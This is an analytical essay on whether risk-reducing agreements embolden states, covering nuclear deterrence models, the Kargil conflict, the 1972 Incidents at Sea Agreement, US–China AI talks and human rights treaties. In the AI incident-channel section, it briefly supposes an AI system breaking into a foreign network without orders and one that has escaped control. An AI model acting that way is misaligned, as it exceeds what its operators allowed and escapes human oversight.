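Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, argued in a 1965 essay that the more stable the nuclear balance, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower levels of violence" (quoted in Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021, *No paradox here?*). A nuclear balance is stable in this sense when neither side could destroy the other's weapons by striking first, so neither has a reason to start a nuclear war. Robert Jervis developed the argument in 1984 but ended up doubting it, because a government that starts a small conflict can't be sure the situation will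 "remain under control".

During the Cold War, American strategists worried that a stable nuclear balance would free the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe with conventional forces. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) reports that many called for steps to make it less stable. They avoided the word "destabilize" and spoke of "coupling" a conventional war to a nuclear one.

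### The logic in numbers

Suppose a government would gain *g* from a provocation. The provocation leads to all-out war with probability *r*, and the war would cost the government *C*. It goes ahead when

*g* > *r·C*

If *g* is 15, *C* is 1,000 and *r* is 2%, the expected loss is 20, so the government holds back. If something cuts *r* to 1%, the expected loss falls to 10 and the government goes ahead, as it would at any *r* below 1.5%.

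In this example, the limits raise the risk of nuclear war from zero to 1%, because the government now provokes its rival, which it never did before. This result depends on the gain from provoking the rival being between 10 and 20. Over the years, a government will have many opportunities of differing value. The next table assumes that their values are spread evenly between 0 and 40.

| Situation | Opportunities the government takes | Chance of all-out war per opportunity |
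|---|---|---|
| Real risk 2%, and leaders know it | 50% | 1% |
| Real risk falls to 1%, but leaders don't notice | 50% | 0.5% |
| Real risk falls to 1%, and leaders know it | 75% | 0.75% |
| Real risk stays at 2%, but leaders believe it is 1% | 75% | 1.5% |

When leaders notice that the risk has halved, they provoke their rival 50% more often. The chance of all-out war still falls, but by half as much as it would have if they had not changed their behavior, so the offset share is 0.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the extra provocations do.

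In the last row, false assurance, the chance of all-out war rises. But Snyder's argument also covers leaders who correctly see that the risk has fallen, because they become bolder too. It therefore applies more to agreements that work than to weak ones, which hardly change the real risk.

In Kroenig and Trager's model, the risk of escalation depends on each side's weapons. Two states decide whether to start a conventional war and then whether to launch a nuclear attack. If one state could destroy most of its rival's arsenal, it would be tempted to do so during any war. The rival knows this and would launch first rather than lose its weapons. Both states therefore expect a conventional war to turn nuclear, so neither starts one. If both arsenals could survive an attack, neither state has much reason to launch, and a conventional war becomes a realistic option.

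The model also has a solution in which both states would always launch once a war began, so neither ever challenges the other. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear powers have fought many small conflicts.

### Powell's reversal

In a simple model of brinkmanship, the risk of escalation is fixed, and a government decides only whether to act. Robert Powell also let the government choose how much force to use. More force improves its chance of winning but makes nuclear war more likely, which *Threading the Needle* (2025) calls the power–risk tradeoff. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell found that a less stable balance makes large conflicts less likely but small ones more likely.

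This reverses the prediction about small provocations. Suppose a weak state could seize a hilltop from a strong one. The strong state could retake it with a full-scale attack and gain 15, but the attack might lead to a nuclear war in which it would lose 1,000. If the risk of nuclear war is 1%, the expected loss is 10, so the attack is worthwhile and the weak state, expecting this, leaves the hilltop alone. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 20, so the strong state won't attack on that scale and the weak state can take the hilltop.

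Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% therefore causes a provocation in Snyder's account and prevents one in this simplified version of Powell's. The results differ because Snyder's provoker fears that his own move will escalate, while Powell's relies on his victim fearing that retaliation will escalate. Kroenig and Trager accept that Powell's situation can occur but expect it to be the exception.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argued that the length of a war matters too, because a long one leaves more time for a false alarm or a misread map. In his model, the chance that a war turns nuclear is

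*n* / (*n* + *α*/(*w*(1 − *w*)))

where *w* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *n* is the rate at which nuclear accidents happen during the fighting, and *α* sets how quickly wars end by ordinary means. With *n* = 0.01 and *α* = 0.25, an even fight has about a 1% chance of turning nuclear. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the fight is shorter and the risk is about 0.4%.

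A government that fears nuclear war may therefore use more force to end the fighting sooner. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly. He also found that greater nuclear danger leads to fewer wars, as Snyder would expect. But if neither side values a territory highly, the danger can make the defender unwilling to fight for it, and the challenger can take it without a war.

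Anyone who claims that an agreement will embolden a rival therefore needs to say which rival and how. An agreement that makes escalation less likely could encourage a strong state to use its army but discourage a weak one from relying on its neighbour's fear of escalation.

### Do nuclear rivals fight more small conflicts?

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs of states around the world. When both states had nuclear weapons, war between them was much less likely, but they took more risks in less intense disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

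Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, repeated the exercise with methods they considered more suitable. They found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less aggressive at low levels of conflict. They noted that earlier work implied nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Nobody can measure an effect that large from a few dozen pairs, so the number probably reflects how few wars between nuclear powers the data contained.

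They did find more low-level conflict when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons. They attributed this to nuclear states expanding their interests after getting the bomb, not to the weapons shielding them from stronger opponents. If they are right, some of the boldness that people blame on feeling safe has a different cause.

Bailo and Goldsmith objected to comparing nuclear pairs with every other pair of states. On their conflict scale, which runs from 0 to 6, the average is 0.25 for nuclear pairs and 0.01 for pairs without nuclear weapons. But the second group has 13,813 pairs, most of which have no reason to fight. Countries that build nuclear weapons tend to have enemies, so they would probably have had more conflicts than average even without them. The nuclear group also includes allies such as Britain and France, and 25 of its 44 pairs had no conflict. Bell and Miller controlled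 for earlier conflict, which helps, but Bailo and Goldsmith thought the comparison still included too many irrelevant pairs.

They instead used a method called synthetic control, comparing each pair of nuclear rivals with a weighted mix of other pairs. They chose the weights so that the mix had a similar history of conflict to the real pair before both rivals had the bomb. If the real pair then fought more than the mix, nuclear weapons might be the reason.

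| Rivals | Both nuclear from | Largest parts of the comparison | Later conflict, relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32% | Much higher |
| China and India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35% | About the same |
| North Korea and the US | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29% | Lower |

Following Powell, they expected the paradox where the weaker state cared more about the dispute. They judged this to be true of Pakistan and North Korea but not of either side in the Chinese–Indian border dispute. So the evidence from India and Pakistan supported the theory and the evidence from North Korea did not, though they had only four years of data after North Korea's first nuclear test.

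The result for India and Pakistan is also weaker than it looks. More than half of the comparison comes from Egypt and Israel, which had been at peace since 1979. Their relations are a doubtful guide to how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons in the 1990s, because by then an insurgency had broken out in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith say that no single pair of countries in the mix is a valid comparison by itself, but a mix can still mislead if its largest part became peaceful for unrelated reasons.

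Their scale also gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same score for deaths. It averages conflict over five years, so the years around 1999 score higher than those around the far bloodier war of 1971, which followed a quiet period. The increase after 1990 therefore reflects more persistent clashes between the two countries rather than more deaths, which is close to what the paradox predicts.

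Kroenig and Trager came closest to testing Snyder's original claim, which is about how stable the nuclear balance is, not just whether both states have the bomb. In a working paper, they studied only pairs of nuclear states from 1950 to 1992. They counted a pair as stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a military dispute in 10% of years, compared with 4% for unstable pairs.

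After adjusting for distance, trade, democracy and conventional strength, they estimated that stability raised the annual chance of a dispute by 952%, from about 0.05% to 0.5% for an average pair. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the range for stable pairs runs from almost zero to 3.4%. The dataset has only 46 disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

A state with missiles and submarines that can reach a distant rival usually also has ships and aircraft that can operate far from home, which could produce more disputes even if nobody felt safer. Kroenig and Trager tried to rule out another explanation, that states which expect conflict build more secure arsenals. They removed the main nuclear rivals, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, from their analysis and still found the effect. This makes their result harder to dismiss, but it doesn't separate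 the effect of a secure arsenal from that of being a global power.

These studies give the paradox some support but don't establish it. The 10% and 4% figures are the best evidence for it, and the absence of any increase between China and India is good evidence that it isn't universal.

### The Kargil conflict

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Indian soldiers discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil. India forced them back by the end of July 1999 in fighting that killed more than 1,000 people, but its ground forces stayed on their own side of the line.

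Pakistan had tried something similar in August 1965, when neither country had nuclear weapons. It sent infiltrators into Kashmir, and within weeks India invaded Pakistan itself. This suggests that Pakistan would have wanted to provoke India even without nuclear weapons. If the weapons made a difference, they more likely did so by limiting India's response, as in Powell's model.

Scholars disagree about why India held back in the conflict. Bailo and Goldsmith contrast the explanations of Paul Kapur and Sumit Ganguly. Kapur relied on V.P. Malik, the Indian army chief at the time, who said political leaders held back because they wanted international support. Ganguly thought world opinion could not have restrained a government that was willing to use force and faced an angry public and an election. He inferred that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had restrained it, though he had no clear public statement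 to confirm this.

Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that anyone can settle the question with the available evidence. The two explanations may also overlap, since foreign governments were so worried about the fighting partly because both sides had nuclear weapons.

There is less evidence about Pakistan's motives. Kapur quoted the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto as saying that Pakistan saw its nuclear capability as a deterrent, since a conventional war could turn nuclear. But a leader can believe that her weapons deter an invasion without wanting to start a fight, and Bhutto was not in office during the Kargil conflict.

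Kargil also followed an agreement. In February 1999, the two prime ministers signed the Lahore Declaration, in which they promised to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Most accounts say that Pakistani officers had planned the operation before the summit, so the declaration can't have given them the idea, even though the fighting came after it. The declaration might have made India less watchful along the Line of Control, which would be a case of lulling.

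Cohen, a political scientist, argues that the paradox does explain nuclear South Asia but that the boldness doesn't last. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army during Kargil, was president during the ten-month military standoff with India that ended in 2002. Cohen suggests that he may have become more moderate because he feared an imminent nuclear war, much as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did after the Cuban missile crisis. If so, leaders who overestimate their safety can become more cautious after a scare, as careless drivers do, though the standoff could easily have led to war first.

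The paradox can also support opposite conclusions about the same war. In E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*, Bailo and Goldsmith describe how commentators applied it to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Andrew Kydd thought it gave hope that the war would stay limited, while Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson thought it made a wider conventional war more likely. Bailo and Goldsmith complain that nobody has defined where low-level conflict ends, which makes the theory hard to use or disprove.

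### A test at sea

These studies all examine the effects of weapons rather than agreements. When a state acquires a nuclear arsenal, all-out war against it becomes far more dangerous. An agreement between states that already have arsenals usually changes the risk much less, so any effect on their behaviour should be smaller too. Finding out whether agreements embolden states requires looking at what rivals did after signing one.

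The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful case because it was meant to keep small confrontations from becoming dangerous. In the 1960s, the two countries' warships bumped each other and their aircraft made mock attacks. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes how a Soviet bomber crashed in May 1968 while making close passes of the American aircraft carrier Essex, killing the bomber's crew. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports that Soviet warships had serious collisions with American destroyers in 1970 and 1971.

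The two governments signed the agreement on 25 May 1972. It banned simulated attacks and required warnings of dangerous activities, and ships had to keep well clear of each other. It had no inspectors or penalties, but a captain could see a violation from his own bridge, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints.

Incidents between the navies fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of their agreeing on rules and a way to settle disputes, according to Pedrozo. If protection from disaster makes people bolder, the navies might have taken more chances instead. In October 1973, when the two countries backed opposite sides in a Middle Eastern war, they sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

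Pedrozo took these counts from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and they don't show whether incidents were already falling before 1972. The agreement may deserve only part of the credit, because relations were also improving more broadly, as shown by the two countries signing SALT I the day after this agreement. But the agreement could have caused a net increase in incidents only if they would have fallen below 40 without it.

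The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also reports a substantial drop in incidents over the first decade. The foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a book on the subject, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents between the United States and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. At 40 a year, the Soviet navy alone would have reached that total in eight years. Either incidents fell well below 40 a year or the two figures measure different things.

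The agreement also remained in use during a bad year for US-Soviet relations. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, its navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure, and Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded its Pacific Fleet, said the Soviets then stopped.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test Snyder's argument, which is about what people do when a treaty makes the worst outcome less likely and leaves smaller provocations alone. This agreement restricted the provocations themselves, so we should also look at conduct it didn't cover.

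The 1972 agreement had no rules for encounters between submarines because the Americans insisted on leaving them out. American and Soviet submarines had collided before 1972, and an American missile submarine hit a Soviet one off Scotland in 1974. The two navies kept such collisions secret, so there is no reliable count to show whether they became more common. The agreement also did not cover the sea close to a country's coast. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The Americans had sailed there to assert a right of passage, and both sides had reasons for the confrontation that were unrelated to any sense of safety the agreement gave them.

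Zhang's *Beyond Competition* concludes from American records that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation" and did not reduce tension. Tension may not have fallen, but the agreement was meant to change the form of confrontation, and ships that follow each other at a safe distance are less likely to start a war than ships that collide.

The agreement probably avoided the problem because a collision would damage both ships and might kill both crews. A captain who broke the rules but still relied on them for protection would have had to trust the rival he was provoking. The navies also gained little from most of the harassment, so *g* was small in the simple model.

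China and the United States signed a looser agreement in 1998, which set up annual talks on safety at sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it borrowed many provisions from the 1972 text but left out the special signals that American and Soviet ships used. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. In 2009, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels stopped in front of an American surveillance ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

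The 1998 agreement probably did not cause these incidents, because China openly objected to American surveillance near its coast. But the incidents show that a rival can most easily evade a navy-to-navy agreement, and keep up the pressure, by using people the agreement doesn't bind. Pedrozo opposed a full Chinese version of the 1972 agreement partly because fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian agencies did most of the harassing, and it would not apply to them.

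### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement sets a limit at the top, since it covers the most destructive decision a government can make and nothing below it. It also has no verification, which would require giving inspectors access to each country's most secret computer systems.

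For Snyder's mechanism to work, the statement must make the governments see less risk in something they would like to do. Cyber operations are the most plausible candidate. An attack on a rival's military networks might confuse an automated launch system, but a human commander might notice the mistake.

Suppose a cyber operation has a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, and a tenth of that risk comes from automated launch decisions. Even if the statement removed that tenth, the total risk would fall only to 1.8%. If nuclear war counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss falls from 20 to 18, so an operation worth 15 is still not worthwhile. The real change is probably smaller, because the United States had already committed to human control in 2022 and China had no known plan to give it up. Most cyber operations also carry far less nuclear risk. Their planners worry more about exposure,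 sanctions and counterattacks, and the statement affects none of these.

The case is weaker for military AI in general. The statement doesn't make it safer to put AI in drones, targeting software or intelligence systems, except perhaps where these operate close to nuclear forces. Officials might treat a limit that covers only nuclear weapons as permission to use AI elsewhere, but that would change what seems acceptable, not how much harm they expect. The later Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in military decisions leaves fewer uses without a limit.

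Human control over nuclear launches has even less to do with racing to build more capable AI. A company or government that trains a powerful model too hastily risks an accident, a theft or a hostile reaction from its rival, and requiring a president rather than a computer to order a nuclear strike makes none of these less likely.

### The AI incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The US government calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November, so in early October 2026 there was no record of conduct yet.

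The channel is more likely than the nuclear statement to reduce the consequences of a provocation, because it is meant to keep an accident from becoming a crisis. If an AI system broke into a foreign network without orders, its government could explain this quickly and the victim might not retaliate. But an official planning a deliberate operation could count on using the same explanation if the victim discovered it. That explanation was harder to use under the 1972 agreement, because a captain could see who had steered into his ship. Investigators may need weeks to establish who ran a cyber operation, and may still not know whether anyone ordered it.

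In the earlier example, an operation worth 15 would become attractive if officials believed that the channel cut the risk of serious escalation from 2% to 1%, but they have little reason to believe that yet. When the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An official who remembers that will not assume that anyone will answer on the new channel, let alone believe his account.

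Researchers could look for the effect by comparing Chinese operations against the United States with Chinese operations against similar countries that lack such a channel, like Japan. They could do the same for American operations. If operations rose only between China and the United States, that would be a warning sign. However, public counts depend on what victims detect and choose to announce, and governments that talk regularly may report more incidents or settle more of them in private.

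The channel could have a similar but smaller effect on military AI. A navy that expects to be able to explain a drone's mistake may deploy the drone sooner. But if the channel halves the chance that a mistake escalates, the navies would have to make twice as many mistakes to cancel the benefit.

The channel might make an accident somewhat less harmful by letting one government warn the other about an AI system that had escaped control. But developers race mainly for commercial and military advantage, and a telephone line doesn't change the size of that advantage or the chance of losing it to a competitor. Regular talks could even slow developers a little if officials heard about accidents on the other side that they would otherwise have missed.

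## Do human rights treaties give cover to violators?

Breaches of the Incidents at Sea Agreement were easy to see, but a government that tortures prisoners usually does so in secret. Other governments lose little by ignoring the torture, and they can't retaliate in kind, since no government would threaten to torture its own citizens in response. A government can therefore easily join a human rights treaty without intending to comply.

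Hathaway (2002), a Yale law professor, explained in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* how ratifying a treaty, or formally accepting it as binding, might make abuse worse. Foreign governments, investors and campaigners take ratification as a sign of commitment and ease their pressure for reform. Few of them can check whether the government complies, so one that never meant to can abuse people with fewer consequences than before.

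In this story, ratification falsely reassures outsiders, who then relax, but the government isn't mistaken about anything. In the activity model used earlier for drivers, let *a* be the amount of abuse and *x* the foreign pressure that each unit of abuse brings. With *b* = 10 and *x* = 4, the government commits 6 units. If ratification lowers the pressure to 3, it commits 7. If ratification reassures nobody, it still commits 6, and the treaty is ineffective but not harmful.

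### What the early studies found

Hathaway's data covered 166 countries between 1960 and 1999. She measured genocide, torture, the fairness of trials, civil liberties and the share of men in parliament. She scored countries on torture and trials herself, using the US State Department's annual country reports.

Countries that had ratified a worldwide treaty usually had slightly better records than those that hadn't. But governments that already behave well may be more willing to ratify, so Hathaway estimated the record to expect from each country, given its wealth, population, wars, level of democracy, foreign trade and aid, and its record the year before. She then checked whether treaty members did better or worse than expected. In the table, lower numbers are always better.

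| Treaty | Measure | Members' average | Non-members' average | Members' record after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Genocide, 0 to 5 | 0.074 | 0.093 | Worse than expected in one version |
| Torture Convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 | Worse than expected in one version |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Civil liberties, 1 to 8 | 3.77 | 4.66 | No clear difference |
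| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Men in parliament | 91% | 93% | No clear difference |
| American torture convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 2.96 | Worse than expected |

The results for genocide and torture depend on whether Hathaway's analysis gives each country its own fixed baseline, which allows for lasting differences between countries that her other variables missed. Members of the Genocide Convention did significantly worse than expected only with these baselines, and members of the Torture Convention did so only without them, so the evidence that either treaty causes abuse is weak. The result for the American torture convention is more robust because it appeared both with and without the baselines.

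Full democracies, the countries with the top score on a ten-point scale, did better in some areas. Those that ratified had more women in parliament than expected, and those that accepted a protocol letting individuals complain to a UN committee had better civil liberties. This fits Hathaway's explanation, because a free press and opposition parties can expose a government that breaks its promise. She also reported less genocide than expected among democratic members of the Genocide Convention. For that result she had to include countries just below the top score, because no full democracy in her data had committed genocide.

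The democracies' record on torture fits less well. Full democracies that joined the Torture Convention had more torture than expected. When Hathaway widened the group to countries that scored 6 or more for democracy, only the genocide result still held.

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They gave each state a yearly score from 1 to 5 for political killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Members of each of six UN treaties had worse records than expected, and the difference was statistically significant for every treaty except the one on racial discrimination. They report that Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992 and that its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

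They argued that ratifying a treaty can protect an abusive government by making it look legitimate and harder to criticise. But they admitted that they couldn't tell whether treaties had encouraged abuse or had only failed to stop governments that were already becoming more violent. When they allowed for anything that affected all countries in the same year, the estimated effect fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant, although that version also left out each state's earlier record.

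### Which governments join

Many of the worst abusers have ratified human rights treaties. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer (2008), in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, found that of the states monitors considered extreme abusers in 2002, 68% had ratified the Torture Convention and 95% the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Hathaway named Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the Torture Convention members with well-documented abuses. This evidence shows that insincere or incapable governments join, but not that joining made them worse.

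The political scientist James Vreeland offered another explanation in 2008 for why members of the Torture Convention torture so much. He argued that dictators who tolerate several parties are more likely both to torture and to ratify the treaty. Few people dare to challenge a dictator who bans all opposition parties, so he has fewer opponents to torture. When a dictator allows several parties, some of their supporters go further than he will tolerate, and his police torture them. Those parties also demand concessions, and signing a treaty is an easy one to make.

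Suppose that ten multi-party dictatorships each have 60 cases of torture a year, and ten dictatorships without opposition parties each have 20. Eight of the multi-party dictatorships ratify the treaty, but only two of the others do. The ratifiers average 52 cases and the non-ratifiers 28, even though the treaty has changed nothing. Hathaway's adjustment for the level of democracy might not remove this difference, since both kinds of dictatorship can get a low democracy score.

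Hafner-Burton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who joins. They found that repressive governments were more likely to ratify if they faced few constraints at home, because nobody there could make them keep their commitments. The findings may differ partly because Vreeland studied only one treaty and they studied seven.

On either view there is a selection effect, and researchers have tried several ways to correct for it. In 2005 Jana von Stein developed one for an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted the rule mostly kept it. Von Stein estimated the decision to accept and the later conduct together, to allow for unmeasured influences on both, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. She concluded that governments had mostly accepted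 the rule when they were going to follow it anyway, and that the promise itself had little effect.

Her study shows that selection can make a treaty look better than it is, whereas in Vreeland's account selection makes a treaty look worse. Her method is also hard to apply to human rights, because it works best with a variable that affects whether a government ratifies but has no separate effect on how it treats people. Hathaway looked for one and couldn't find it.

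In 2010, Daniel Hill used matching to compare ratifiers with non-ratifiers that looked similar in other respects. Members of the Torture Convention and the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still had worse records, but members of the UN convention on discrimination against women had better ones. Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a government's sincerity.

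In 2013, Yonatan Lupu tried to account more closely for governments' sincerity. He used their records of joining many other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments, and then compared governments that were about equally willing. Like Hill, he found that women's rights improved under the convention on discrimination. He found no significant effect for the other two treaties, whereas Hill had still found apparent harm after his own correction.

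### Whether abuses rose or monitors became stricter

All these studies rely on reports by organisations such as Amnesty International and the State Department. Over the decades, these monitors have gained better access to information, and they now count more kinds of treatment as abuse. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argued that this hid real improvements.

Suppose that a country has 100 cases of abuse a year when it ratifies a treaty, and monitors report 40% of them. Ten years later, it has 80 cases a year, and monitors report 60%. Reported cases have risen from 40 to 48, so a researcher who relies on the reports will conclude that abuse has risen by a fifth, when it has actually fallen by a fifth. The number of reported cases would have stayed at 40 only if monitors had reported 50% of the later cases.

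Monitoring that grows stricter over time can make treaties look harmful even if monitors treat every country alike. Governments rarely leave a human rights treaty, so membership keeps growing, and the years after ratification fall disproportionately in the later, stricter period. This may be why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's result weakened when they allowed for changes that affected every country in the same year.

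Fariss built new scores that corrected for the changing standard. By these scores, countries that had ratified human rights treaties had better records than countries that had not.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged the correction in 2018. They argued that Fariss's method gave great weight to rare mass killings and little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. To show this, they replaced all the data on the common abuses with random numbers and got the same improving trend. When they gave every kind of abuse a similar influence on the scores, the improvement disappeared.

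Fariss replied in 2019 that his critics had misunderstood what was changing. They had examined how academics turn reports into scores, while his argument was about how monitors write the reports. He ran simulations and tried other ways of modelling change over time, and still found that human rights had improved.

The test with random numbers is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know about torture in particular, because a government can stop massacring villagers and go on torturing prisoners. Fariss is probably right that monitors have become stricter, so uncorrected scores exaggerate any harm from the treaties, but the size of the exaggeration is much less certain.

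Even if Fariss's scores are right, the treaties may not have caused the improvement they show. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, used his data and pointed out that repression began to ease in the 1970s, before the Torture Convention existed. Anything that became more common over the same decades, including treaty ratification, will correlate with better human rights.

To see how serious this problem was, Chilton and Posner repeated the analysis many times with randomly assigned treaty ratifications. The estimated benefits of the real treaties fell within the range that these random ratifications produced. They used simple models and said that more complex ones might give different results. But their test leaves little reason for confidence that the worldwide treaties have improved human rights in general, or, given Fariss's work, that they have made things worse.

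### Whether ratifiers are rewarded

Researchers can also test the cover argument without measuring abuse, by checking whether governments gain anything when they ratify. In *Rewards for Ratification*, Nielsen and Simmons (2014) checked whether states received more foreign aid, trade and investment agreements, or public praise after joining four prominent human rights treaties. They found almost no evidence that states did.

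Nielsen and Simmons also doubted that it made sense to expect foreign governments to reward a state just for ratifying a treaty. If those governments care enough about human rights to reward a promise, they will probably care whether the state keeps it. When the US Congress restricted aid to severe violators in 1975, it commissioned reports on how each country actually treated people instead of looking at which treaties the country had signed. The European Union can make its agreements conditional on human rights, but Nielsen and Simmons knew of no case in which it had used that power because a state refused to ratify a treaty.

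This is a serious problem for the claim that ratification gives cover. A dictator might still ratify in the hope of rewards that never come, but he would be no freer to abuse people than before, so *x* would stay at 4 in the model.

However, a government could gain from softer criticism even if nobody praised it or sent it money. There is a little evidence of this. While scoring the State Department's reports, Hathaway noticed that they almost always went easier on a country in the year it ratified and for a short time afterwards. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui took a small random sample of countries and compared the reports from three years before each country joined the Torture Convention, the year it joined and three years later. They found no consistent increase in how much the reports said about torture.

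If Hathaway's impression is right, governments may face less criticism for a short time after ratifying. That could help a government get through one difficult year, but it's unlikely to explain abuses that continue for decades. In her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons similarly thought that some governments ratify insincerely to avoid criticism, but that this works only in the short run and when outsiders know little about what they are doing.

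### How an empty promise can acquire force

Simmons also argued that a government that ratifies a treaty insincerely may come to regret it. Ratification can put reforms that leaders would rather ignore on the political agenda. It also gives lawyers a text to cite in court and activists a standard that their own government has accepted.

She expected these effects to be strongest in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship. People in stable democracies already have most of the rights in question, while in stable dictatorships judges aren't independent and protest is too dangerous. According to Chilton and Posner, she studied thirteen agreements and found that seven were associated with better practices, mostly in these in-between countries.

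The Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet is the best-known example of a ruler who got into legal trouble because of a treaty his own government had joined. Chile ratified the Torture Convention in 1988, and ten years later British police arrested Pinochet in London because Spain wanted to try him. In 1999, the House of Lords ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. The British government sent him home in 2000 on health grounds, and he died in 2006 without a conviction. The ruling came too late to protect anyone tortured under his government, though it may have worried other former dictators.

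Suppose that in the model, ratification lowers foreign pressure on the government from 4 to 3, but lawsuits and protests at home add 2. Total pressure rises to 5, and abuse falls from 6 units to 5. If judges take orders from the president, there is no domestic pressure, so the total falls to 3 and abuse rises to 7. The same treaty could therefore give cover to a secure dictator and constrain a weak one.

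Simmons's statistical results have the same problem as the others. A country that is becoming democratic is likely to ratify treaties and reform its police at about the same time, whether or not one leads to the other. Chilton and Posner didn't test effects that appear only in certain kinds of country, so they can't settle whether she is right.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better human rights records than expected. They argued that these organisations use the ideas in the treaties to press governments, whether or not those governments have ratified them. If so, comparing states that ratified with states that did not misses part of the benefit, because a treaty could improve both. But governments that let their people join international organisations are probably less repressive to begin with,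 which could also explain their better records.

### A synthesis of 224 studies

In 2022, the global health lawyer Steven Hoffman and his colleagues published a review of research on treaties of every kind. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

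Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. On average, treaties on human rights, the environment, security, maritime matters and humanitarian problems had no measurable effect. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to notice and retaliate, which is not true of most human rights treaties. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that two of the largest social benefits in the review came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which reduced child labour and made migration to new member countries easier.

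Among treaties outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the researchers' published plan, already included this comparison, so they probably didn't choose it for its striking result.

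The finding fits Iklé's argument that catching a violator achieves little unless somebody punishes him. But selection could explain part of it, because governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already expect to keep. Selection could also explain part of the review's finding on timing. Studies that measured effects from signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from the treaty's entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments see as normal. But governments may sign when they have already begun to change.

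An average effect near zero is not evidence of harm. The review's clearest evidence of harm concerns the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had more harmful results than any other treaty. Studies linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour, and found no improvement in children's health. Poirier and Hoffman say repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences for breaking it. Nielsen and Simmons found almost no such rewards, but they studied other agreements.

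The convention is also unusually hard to study. It opened for ratification in 1989, and 191 states had joined by 2001, so there are hardly any non-members to compare them with. Researchers have to rely mostly on differences in when countries joined and on changes over time, and stricter monitoring can easily make abuse appear to grow. The result on child labour is more worrying, because it doesn't necessarily depend on the judgement of human rights monitors. But countries may have started counting working children more carefully after they joined. To rule that out, researchers would need surveys that asked the same questions before and after ratification.

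## Risk compensation in models of an AI race

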